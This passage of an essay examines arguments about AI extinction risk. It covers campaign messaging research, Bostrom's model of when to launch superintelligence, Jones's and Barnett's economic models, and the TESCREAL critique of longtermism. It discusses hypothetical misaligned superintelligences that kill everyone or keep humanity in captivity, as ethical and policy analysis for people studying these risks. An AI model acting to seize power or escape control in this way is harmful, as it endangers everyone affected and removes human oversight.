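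Soares kept the cosmic premise as his main reason for caring, and his institute kept it as a reason to resume development one day, but neither used it to persuade the public that AI would kill them. Their argument doesn't need it if death is as likely as they say. If Greenblatt is closer to the truth, a campaign based only on deaths still has a strong case for preventing takeover, but it will describe a smaller loss than Soares himself does.

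### What people respond to

MacAskill thought campaigners were bad at guessing which message would work, and in his reply to Alexander he reported tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The three best messages were about preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, the odds that your children or grandchildren would face some disaster, and a good future for "the children of their children". "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people rated how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. MacAskill gave no sample sizes or scores, and nobody tested a message about dying from AI, so this is weak evidence against Alexander. The tests also predate ChatGPT, which gave many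 people their first reason to think about the subject.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran experiments with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. For a longtermist, the last 20% of deaths are much worse than the first 80%, because humanity can't recover from them. In the basic version of one experiment, only about 23% of participants agreed. When the researchers told people that survivors would go on to build a wonderful, long-lasting future, about 77% did. Most people could see the value of the far future, but few thought of it unprompted, and most reacted to the deaths. Someone who wants a quick response therefore has good reason to talk about deaths, as Alexander recommended.

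Critics of the extinction message often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms such as bias and disinformation, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not detectably less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. Reading headlines is very brief exposure to a message, and survey answers don't show how money or parliamentary time is divided, but this is still better evidence than either side had before. None of these studies measured whether "everyone dies" makes people support a worldwide ban, which is what MIRI most needs to know.

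### Shorter timelines and persuasion

Campaigners changed their message partly because they thought the danger was closer. Alexander could say "you and everyone you know" only because Cotra's report gave even odds of transformative AI within thirty years. MIRI's staff changed their strategy because they no longer expected researchers to solve alignment before transformative AI arrived. These beliefs would have made present lives more important to the argument even if nobody had been trying to win supporters.

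Persuasion was also a motive, and the campaigners said so. Nanda wanted an argument with fewer premises so that he would lose fewer listeners. Yudkowsky wrote about policymakers' children because he thought nothing less would get his policy adopted. Their basic values seem to have changed much less than their message, since Nanda had never been much of a longtermist and Soares remained devoted to the cosmic endowment.

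The personal message will also lose force sooner than the cosmic one. If progress stalls and the danger moves to 2100, a woman who is forty in 2026 would be 114 by then, so campaigners would need to talk to her about her grandchildren instead.

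## Where cosmic and person-affecting views disagree about building AI

Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century even if nobody builds a superintelligence, and a campaigner who talks only about these people has to account for that. If a superintelligence could keep them alive, a delay that protects later generations might take away their only chance of living longer. So people who care about very different stakes can support the same safety research but may disagree about when to build a superintelligence.

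### Living long enough to benefit

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what his argument means for a utilitarian with the person-affecting view. In principle, that view covers people alive now and people who will exist whatever we do. But almost anything we do that affects the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and therefore who is born. In practice, then, the view covers hardly anyone who isn't already alive or conceived.

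Bostrom first supposes that none of the six billion people alive in 2003 will live to use the resources of other stars. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of them, or 240 billion years in total. He considers this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but a donor might still do more good elsewhere.

He then withdraws the supposition. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thinks nobody should put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in our lifetimes below about 1%. People who benefited might live for billions of subjective years with enlarged minds. Extra money soon stops making people much happier, and he observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But he doubts that extra years and mental powers lose their value so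 quickly. If they don't, the stakes can be astronomical even for someone who counts only people alive today.

Total and person-affecting utilitarians still disagree about timing. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed. A person-affecting utilitarian wants the people alive today to reach the stars, not just their descendants, so she has to weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills them against the risk that they die of old age first. Bostrom gave no figures for this comparison in 2003.

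### A bet on 1,400 years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only existing people and leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette.

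In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. If we never do, people live another 40 years on average. If we do and it goes well, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

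(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If people would live only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is. If superintelligence gave us 60 years and made each of them twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

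Most people probably don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, so he adds a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. Applying it to a simple choice between 40 years and 1,400 lowers the limit only to about 93%. But researchers measured that risk aversion using ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to a lifespan of a thousand years.

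Bostrom agrees that if a life is full at about seventy and further years add little, it would be better to launch superintelligence much later. He rejects this view of life because he thinks people get it from seeing the pain and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might abolish. He may be right, but a reader who disagrees with him has much less reason to favour an early launch.

### How long to wait

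We could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, each person's expected remaining years are

years lived while waiting + (chance of surviving the wait) × (chance that the launch succeeds) × 1,400.

Bostrom doesn't discuss the following case, but his formula covers it. Suppose that waiting ten years cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and that 1 in 40 people dies each year, the rate he uses. About 78% of people survive the wait. Launching now gives each person

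0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120

expected years, and waiting gives

8.8 + 0.78 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 990.

Someone who counts only the living should launch now. Under Bostrom's 2003 rule, however, the same reduction in risk of ten percentage points is worth a delay of more than 100 million years. If waiting cut the risk from 50% to 10%, launching now would give 700 years and waiting would still give 990, so waiting would be better on both views.

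The first verdict, however, depends on a simplification. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it also means that 22% of people die within ten years. Most deaths happen in old age, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 8% of the world's population in a decade. If 92% of people survive the wait, waiting gives about 1,170 expected years, and even someone who counts only the living should wait. She should still launch immediately if waiting ten years would lower the risk only from 20% to 15%. So the two views still conflict, but over smaller gains in safety than Bostrom's death rate implies.

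Some people also have more reason to hurry than the average person. An eighty-year-old, for example, may have no better than an even chance of surviving ten more years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually bring the launch forward.

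The best time to launch also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. The table applies Bostrom's formulas and death rate to a starting risk of 50%. The third column discounts the future at 3% a year, and the fourth also counts life after a successful launch as twice as good.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with discounting | Best wait with discounting and a better life |
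|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years | None |
| 5% | 9 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |

If research progresses very slowly, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths, and if it progresses quickly, a few years of waiting are enough. Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future and lose much of their value. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, since each year of waiting postpones that better life. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy life afterwards, however good it would be.

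We can use similar reasoning for someone with cosmic stakes. For her, the deaths of individuals hardly affect the total, and the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Call that chance *m* per year, and let *r* be the rate at which AI risk falls. If the future is so valuable that the years before the launch don't matter, she should launch when the risk has fallen to

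*m* / (*m* + *r*).

Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and that AI risk falls by 5% a year from 50%. She should wait 64 years, until the risk is about 2%. In the table, someone who counts only the living launches after nine years, when the risk is still 32%. (With a more realistic death rate he would wait longer, though nowhere near 64 years.)

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once people have the finished system and can study it directly. In his more elaborate models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This follows from the assumption that the most useful research comes late, which is plausible but untested. The plan also requires that developers can still stop at that point.

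He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because a real pause could go wrong. A government might exempt its armed forces and move the work into secret military programmes, or a ban that everyone meant to be temporary might become permanent. If superintelligence is the only way humanity could settle the galaxies, a permanent ban would trouble someone concerned with cosmic stakes more than it would trouble people who expect only an ordinary lifespan.

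### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Three years earlier, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used economic models to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

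Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In one version, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, so society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, so society shouldn't start at all.

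Jones then supposes that AI makes everyone infinitely rich overnight. Society should then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 7%, under the same assumption that led it to stop after four and a half years, because money can improve a life only so much. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 30%, because extra years don't lose their value in the model the way extra dollars do. So someone who expects AI to make living people rich but not to help them live much longer has little reason to take the risks that Bostrom's model allows.

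Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI brings only wealth, but rises to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The higher figure seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 advice to put safety first, but Jones compares using AI with never using it, and without it every later generation would have shorter lives too. Someone who cares about distant generations has a strong reason to wait for a safer machine, but may accept more risk than people alive today would if the only alternative is to give up the machine forever.

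Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the models to allow a pause. In 2025, he reported that an error in his code had caused it to miss some of the best choices, and that after the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original results.

### If the catastrophe leaves machines behind

In his 2003 argument for safety, Bostrom treats the destruction of humanity as the loss of everything later generations might have achieved. Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that this is right for an asteroid but wrong for AI, because machines that killed us could build a civilisation of their own, a point MacAskill also made. Barnett considers human extinction in that case an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not an astronomical one.

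He concludes that we should weigh those eight billion lives against what AI could do for the same people, such as curing their diseases. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime.

MacAskill's approach implies that the long-term loss is the difference in value between our future and the machines' future, which needn't be zero. If ours would contain 10²³ good lives and theirs would be worth a millionth less, the difference would equal 10¹⁷ lives, more than ten million times the number of people now alive. Barnett can therefore ignore the far future only if the two civilisations would be exactly equally good or if we can't predict how our actions would affect the difference.

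Barnett relies mainly on the second possibility. He says that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that the delay would permanently put us on a better path. He points out that people reject such claims about housing policy or wars because nobody can forecast their effects over billions of years. This objection is serious, but it is much weaker if the first superintelligences are likely to lock in their goals, because time spent improving those goals could then matter for as long as the machines lasted.

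Even if he is right about the far future, people alive today still have a strong reason to avoid being killed by machines. They have more reason than someone who cares only about the cosmic future, because such a person could accept their deaths if the machines went on to flourish, as some advocates of machine succession do.

Barnett favours faster development largely because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found the problems and fixed them. That method works only if enough people survive each accident to learn from it, so we can't use it to find out whether AI might cause an accident that too few people survive.

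### The verdicts compared

The table compares the total view, applied to a possible cosmic future, with the person-affecting view. The verdicts in the last column assume that people want long and pleasant lives, and do not count any wish for humankind to continue.

| Outcome or choice | Total view with cosmic stakes | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces us | An astronomical loss, if the future would have been good | Terrible, because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives |
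| Machines kill everyone and then flourish | Possibly no loss overall, or even a gain | As terrible as if nothing had replaced us |
| People live comfortably under machines that hold all the power | A nearly total loss if the machines waste the stars | A mild loss, or even a gain, depending on how people live |
| We wait 64 years and the risk falls from 50% to 2% | Worth it if other dangers stay small | Too long for most adults now alive, if success would have greatly extended their lives |
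| AI carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone | Possibly more important than any ordinary problem | 8,000 expected deaths, comparable to other moderate hazards |

The third outcome explains why Bostrom says in his conclusions that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. His main calculations treat the risk as AI killing everyone, but misaligned machines might let people live. If they kept us healthy in pleasant captivity for 1,400 years, that would count as a success in this arithmetic, unless we lowered the quality of those years to reflect our lost freedom. Someone who wanted humanity to make use of the stars would call it an existential catastrophe.

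### What the living want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent, though he doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want, including his own concern for future generations. He also guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand.

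Launching a superintelligence raises a separate problem of consent, because whoever does it decides for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides about her own operation. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the builders should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

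Häggström had a similar worry about Bostrom's cosmic arithmetic ten years earlier. He imagined a president destroying Germany to protect 10¹⁶ future lives, and warned about politicians taking such reasoning literally, a warning he now repeats. People who don't exist yet dominated the earlier calculation, while the new one leaves them out. Making the stakes smaller in this way doesn't solve the problem, because either calculation could lead someone in power to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

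Readers who commented on Bostrom's paper online made the related objection that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom had already considered affection within families. A grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry it for hers, and he thinks the two wishes roughly cancel out. That seems reasonable for affection between living people, but it doesn't answer the wish for humankind to continue, because hardly anyone has an equally strong wish for it to stop.

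Bostrom told his critics that he was examining the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality and would not defend it as the whole truth. Even a modest concern for later generations changes the result considerably, including for people who don't care about other galaxies. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then be 16% instead of 32%.

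Another reader objected to the 97% figure. The paper allows us to treat the risk as the expected share of people killed. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. But it would leave 240 million people who could have descendants, so anyone who puts some weight on humanity's survival should think the 97% gamble is even worse.

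Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97% risk was "acceptable". The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it leaves out much else that matters. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. These are fair distinctions, and his later models are more cautious. Still, the paper makes the misunderstanding easy, because its table of the simple model's limits is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

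Jones makes the same assumption, treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He points out that many people feel extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

### Paying with money or with time

A government has to choose a policy even though its citizens disagree about these questions. Under the cost-benefit approach that Shulman and Thornley recommend, it could also count whatever its citizens were willing to pay out of concern for future generations.

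This works well for safety research, since funding it needn't delay anyone's medicine. A pause costs money and also delays superintelligence. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

That assumption is optimistic about how quickly the benefits would arrive. Bostrom expects new treatments developed by systems just short of AGI to need lengthy clinical trials, and then more time to reach people around the world. If superintelligence faced similar obstacles and prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, someone who counts only people now alive could support a pause that lowered the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction otherwise needed.

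## Cosmic passages as evidence in the TESCREAL critique

Some critics suspect that people who warn about AI care less about the living than they seem to. The philosopher Émile Torres, who once wrote a book defending longtermism and now campaigns against it, has collected sentences about galaxies, digital minds and trillions of unborn people from Bostrom, Ord, Yudkowsky and others. Most of the quotations are accurate. A critic could use them to explain where the concern about AI came from or what motivated the people who spread it, or to argue that the case for AI safety fails without cosmic hopes.

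### From longtermism to TESCREAL

Torres's *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) opens with Jaan Tallinn's remark that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself until Earth resembles Venus. Torres traces the remark to longtermism. On that view, if what matters most is filling the cosmos with happy posthumans, a disaster that kills billions but lets civilisation recover is only a setback. Torres thinks the doctrine appeals to rich people because it lets them feel morally better for attending to grander things than poverty. In *Against longtermism*, published later that year, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

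Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, then approached Torres about writing a paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A page of the same name from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, opens with the question of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres answer that much of the motivation comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, whose members wanted to improve the human stock. They mainly explain why companies build such systems, and they include people who warn against building them because many of those people belong to the same circles.

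The journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacked the same vision on different grounds in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that settling space, uploading minds and growing without limit are far less feasible than their enthusiasts believe, and that these hopes help billionaires excuse their power. In 2025 Torres concentrated on extinction. Jacobin (2025) introduced an interview with Torres by describing tech leaders who expect digital posthumans to replace humans and see this as progress.

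### The quotations in context

The critics rely heavily on these passages:

| Words quoted | Where they come from | What critics offer them to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002), on world wars and plagues | Longtermists trivialise atrocities |
| "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" | Bostrom (2009), on the collapse of civilisation | Billions of deaths would hardly matter if humanity recovered |
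| "priority number one, two, three, and four" | Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | Every other cause should give way to existential risk |
| "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" | Bostrom, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) | Helping the poor wastes money |
| "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers" | Greaves and MacAskill (2019) | People alive now barely count |
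| "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" | Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013) | Longtermism favours the rich |
| "something beyond the humanity of today" | Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Ord's ideal future has no place for our species |
| "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017), on Larry Page | Leaders of the industry want machines to replace us |
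| "If sacrificing all of humanity were the only way" | Yudkowsky, in conversation with Daniel Faggella | Even people who warn of extinction would accept it |

Bostrom's "priority" sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", which Torres leaves out. Without those words, a conclusion drawn from one moral theory looks like Bostrom's own view. The omission is unfair, but it matters less than it might because Bostrom gave similar advice as his own ten years later. In the "feel-good" passage, which Torres reads correctly, Bostrom says that unrestricted altruism is too scarce to waste, and that we would do well to focus on existential safety if it achieves vastly more good than the alternatives.

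Bostrom wrote about "ripples" while explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risks. We learned to cope with wars and epidemics by living through them, but we can't learn about extinction that way. He calls wars and epidemics tragic for the people they affect, a remark Torres also quotes, but says they didn't much change the total of human happiness or the fate of the species. He isn't advising anyone to ignore wars, though a reader whose family died in one may find the passage cold. In *The Future of Humanity* he suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential disaster as unimaginably bad.

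Greaves and MacAskill wrote that "in the first instance" we can "often" ignore the effects of an action in its first hundred or even thousand years. They dropped the sentence from a later version of their paper. Qualifications such as "often" tend to get lost when people repeat a quotation. Globaia published a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper that gives the sentence as "We may simply ignore", followed by an ellipsis.

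Torres reads Beckstead correctly. Beckstead argued that workers in rich countries produce and invent more, so saving their lives has larger effects on the future. He qualified this with "other things being equal", but saving a life costs far less in a poor country. That difference may justify the usual advice to donate in poor countries, but a longtermist who accepts his reasoning still has to value two otherwise similar people differently because of where they live.

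The words about digital life that Torres quotes as Page's declaration are Tegmark's summary of the position Page took in his argument with Musk. Yudkowsky did say that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but he also said that we don't face this choice. Torres reports this qualification in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) omits it and counts Yudkowsky among people who want our species replaced.

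### Where the ideas came from

Gebru and Torres trace the field's ideas to transhumanism through many people and institutions that carried them from one group to the next. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist group, in 1988, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his Oxford institute later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres explained at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that spelling out such connections for every name in the paper became unmanageable, so they made up the acronym TESCREAL.

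James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that the critics reason like conspiracy theorists. They objected that the critics use the acronym to present quarrelling movements as one hidden force and ignore left-wing futurists. Hughes had run the World Transhumanist Association, so he was also defending his own side.

"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for the genealogy, since most of the evidence is public and nobody needs to have coordinated anything. The objection to bundling the movements together is better. Of the 18 people whom Globaia lists as figures in the seven movements, 13 appear under only one. Bostrom appears under four and Yudkowsky under three. The list understates the overlap, because it puts the AI researcher Ben Goertzel only under cosmism, though Globaia elsewhere describes him as a transhumanist and a participant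 in Extropianism. A few very influential people connect the movements, which is good evidence for the genealogy but little evidence of what an ordinary effective altruist believes. The digest concedes that not everyone associated with the movements holds all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them.

As evidence of a link to eugenics, Gebru and Torres point out that Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists "dysgenic pressures", the old fear that less intelligent people are having more children. But Bostrom also observes that measured intelligence has been rising, and he expects other developments to make the issue moot long before evolution could have much effect. The passage shows that a eugenic worry was familiar enough for him to include, but his case for preventing existential risk doesn't rely on it.

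The critics' genealogy also omits some sources of the argument that a capable machine might resist control, though the organised field does owe a great deal to transhumanists. Good warned in 1958 that machines might exterminate the human race, thirty years before the Extropy Institute opened. Norbert Wiener drew his warning about machines with the wrong purpose from watching a program play checkers, and Russell developed it from the textbook definition of AI.

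Even a complete genealogy would not settle whether the argument is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. That is a good reason to look for eugenic assumptions in old studies, but it does not make a correctly calculated correlation wrong.

### What moved the leading figures

An idea's origins are also weak evidence of motive, because people can adopt an idea for their own reasons. Better evidence would be what people say about their own aims, especially when it might embarrass them, and what they choose when present and future interests conflict.

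In a conversation that Torres quotes in the Truthdig review, Yudkowsky describes a happy future of "beings of light" living on computers powered by the sun, and says that this "was always the point" for everyone who had been in the field a long time. The statement is hard to dismiss as evidence of his own motives, and it fits Soares's statement that he cares most about the cosmic endowment. But it is only one man's opinion about what motivated everyone else. Nanda, for example, was highly sceptical of the total view and worked on AI safety full time.

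In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan concedes that people in Silicon Valley share premises that outsiders may not notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that the human mind isn't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from us can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech, as a medieval peasant would readily see. But people can take part in such a debate without accepting all of its premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats them as if they were.

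Torres also says that Yudkowsky and Soares want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible", once it is safe. Their conduct counts against this claim, because MIRI has campaigned for governments to impose a very long halt on frontier development. If the halt outlasted their lives, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their own chance of reaching the future they want. MIRI has written that never building such systems would be tragic, which shows that the two want superintelligence eventually but gives no sign that they are in a hurry.

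Torres begins the Truthdig review with Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In 1996 he predicted that the Singularity would come in 2021, a date he later changed to 2025. He also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and thought his own team would probably build a superintelligence between 2008 and 2010. These failures are a good reason to discount his dates, but they are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

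### Whether the case for safety needs the cosmos

Torres has come close to testing the case for safety without the cosmic hopes, and the conclusion still held. In the peer-reviewed paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks why it would be bad if a machine killed everyone. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, while further-loss views hold that the absence of later generations and their achievements would be bad too.

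Torres holds an equivalence view "with some qualifications", but still considers extinction by AI unimaginably terrible. People struggle to feel the size of such a large death toll, so Torres suggests breaking it up, for instance by writing a million deaths as ten lots of 100,000. The last people might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nobody could comfort them by saying that it wasn't the end of the world. For these reasons, which don't depend on humans settling other galaxies, Torres thinks we may have very strong grounds for doing everything we can to avoid extinction.

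In the Truthdig review, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres also argues that nobody could ever control such a machine, and so calls for a permanent ban, a stricter conclusion than theirs. To support this, Torres borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a system that keeps rewriting itself would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was safe, which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

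The comparison is suggestive, but conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has established a similar law for software. Torres's word "inevitable" may also depend on a long future. If a controlled superintelligence carried a 0.1% risk of disaster each year, the chance of disaster would be about 5% over fifty years and more than 99% over five thousand. Someone who cared only about people now alive might accept the 5% risk in exchange for cures and wealth. To call a ban necessary for the sake of those people alone, Torres has to argue that the yearly risk would be high.

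Gebru and Torres make a safety argument of their own, about present harm. They recommend building systems for defined tasks that engineers can test, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They object to companies that talk about safety to escape accountability while continuing to build, and a person can share that objection without thinking the danger is imaginary.

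The critics do establish that one important claim depends on the future, namely the claim about how to rank causes. Current Affairs reports an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that every $100 spent on making superintelligence safe is worth a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people could exist in the future. The estimate implies that $100 lowers the risk by

10¹² ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹².

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same reduction saves 0.008 of the 8 billion people now alive, which is one life for every $12,500. American agencies would consider that extremely cheap, but the best health charities can save a life for about $4,300. So with the future included, AI safety beats mosquito nets by an enormous margin, and without it the nets win by a factor of about three. (The supposed reduction is as uncertain here as in every other calculation of this kind.)

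In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield says that many criticisms of Bostrom ring true but that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, don't face the same problems. This is right about Ord, who gives several grounds for avoiding extinction and distrusts arguments from tiny probabilities. It is less convincing about Greaves and MacAskill, whom Belfield also mentions, because they arrive at their trillion lives by the same kind of multiplication as Bostrom.

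Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on tiny probabilities. People who reorganise their lives around AI generally expect it within decades, and nobody seems to do so on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan says that people who fear being led from one strange conclusion to the next talk of "getting off the crazy train", though they can rarely explain why they get off where they do. Torres answers that a politician might stay on. Häggström likewise fears a leader who takes the arithmetic literally. This is a good reason to keep 10⁵⁸ future lives out of policy documents, but it doesn't show that a calculation using only 8 billion lives is wrong.

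Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and one who doesn't will worry about the climate. Torres's doubt that superintelligence is close supports this argument. But Brennan later says the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia ought to look like, which contradicts the earlier claim. The $100 example shows that values matter too, because two donors who agree on every probability can still give to different causes.

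Becker's doubts about space fit the same pattern. If nobody can ever settle another star, most of the future lives Bostrom counts will never exist, and any argument for ranking causes that depends on them fails. The danger to people on Earth depends instead on whether machines could become far more capable than us. Becker doubts that too, and if he were right about it, the case for AI safety would be weaker.

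### Who counts as human

The critics' most persuasive argument concerns the word "humanity". Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres quotes a definition by Greaves and MacAskill in which "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even if they are not biological. Under this definition, humanity would not be extinct if our species died out but such descendants survived.

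In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Two people can both say that we must prevent human extinction while one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other only wants it to have worthy heirs. Torres thinks most listeners assume the first meaning but many speakers intend the second. Even Ord, a moderate writer, expects humanity's full potential to require transforming ourselves, and says that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander our legacy.

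The ambiguity doesn't matter for the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their machine kills everyone and leaves something bleak behind, so both kinds of extinction happen, or at least no successor survives that they would count as human. Someone who loves our species and someone who hopes for beings of light should both want to stop that machine.

They disagree about what should happen if alignment succeeds. Torres thinks a controlled superintelligence would also lead to our extinction, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources we consume. The philosopher Derek Shiller has proposed something similar, that we "engineer our extinction" by choosing to have artificial children. Most of the writers Torres criticises don't go that far. Torres calls their position "extinction neutralism", meaning indifference to whether we survive once posthumans exist, and says it would have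 the same result in practice.

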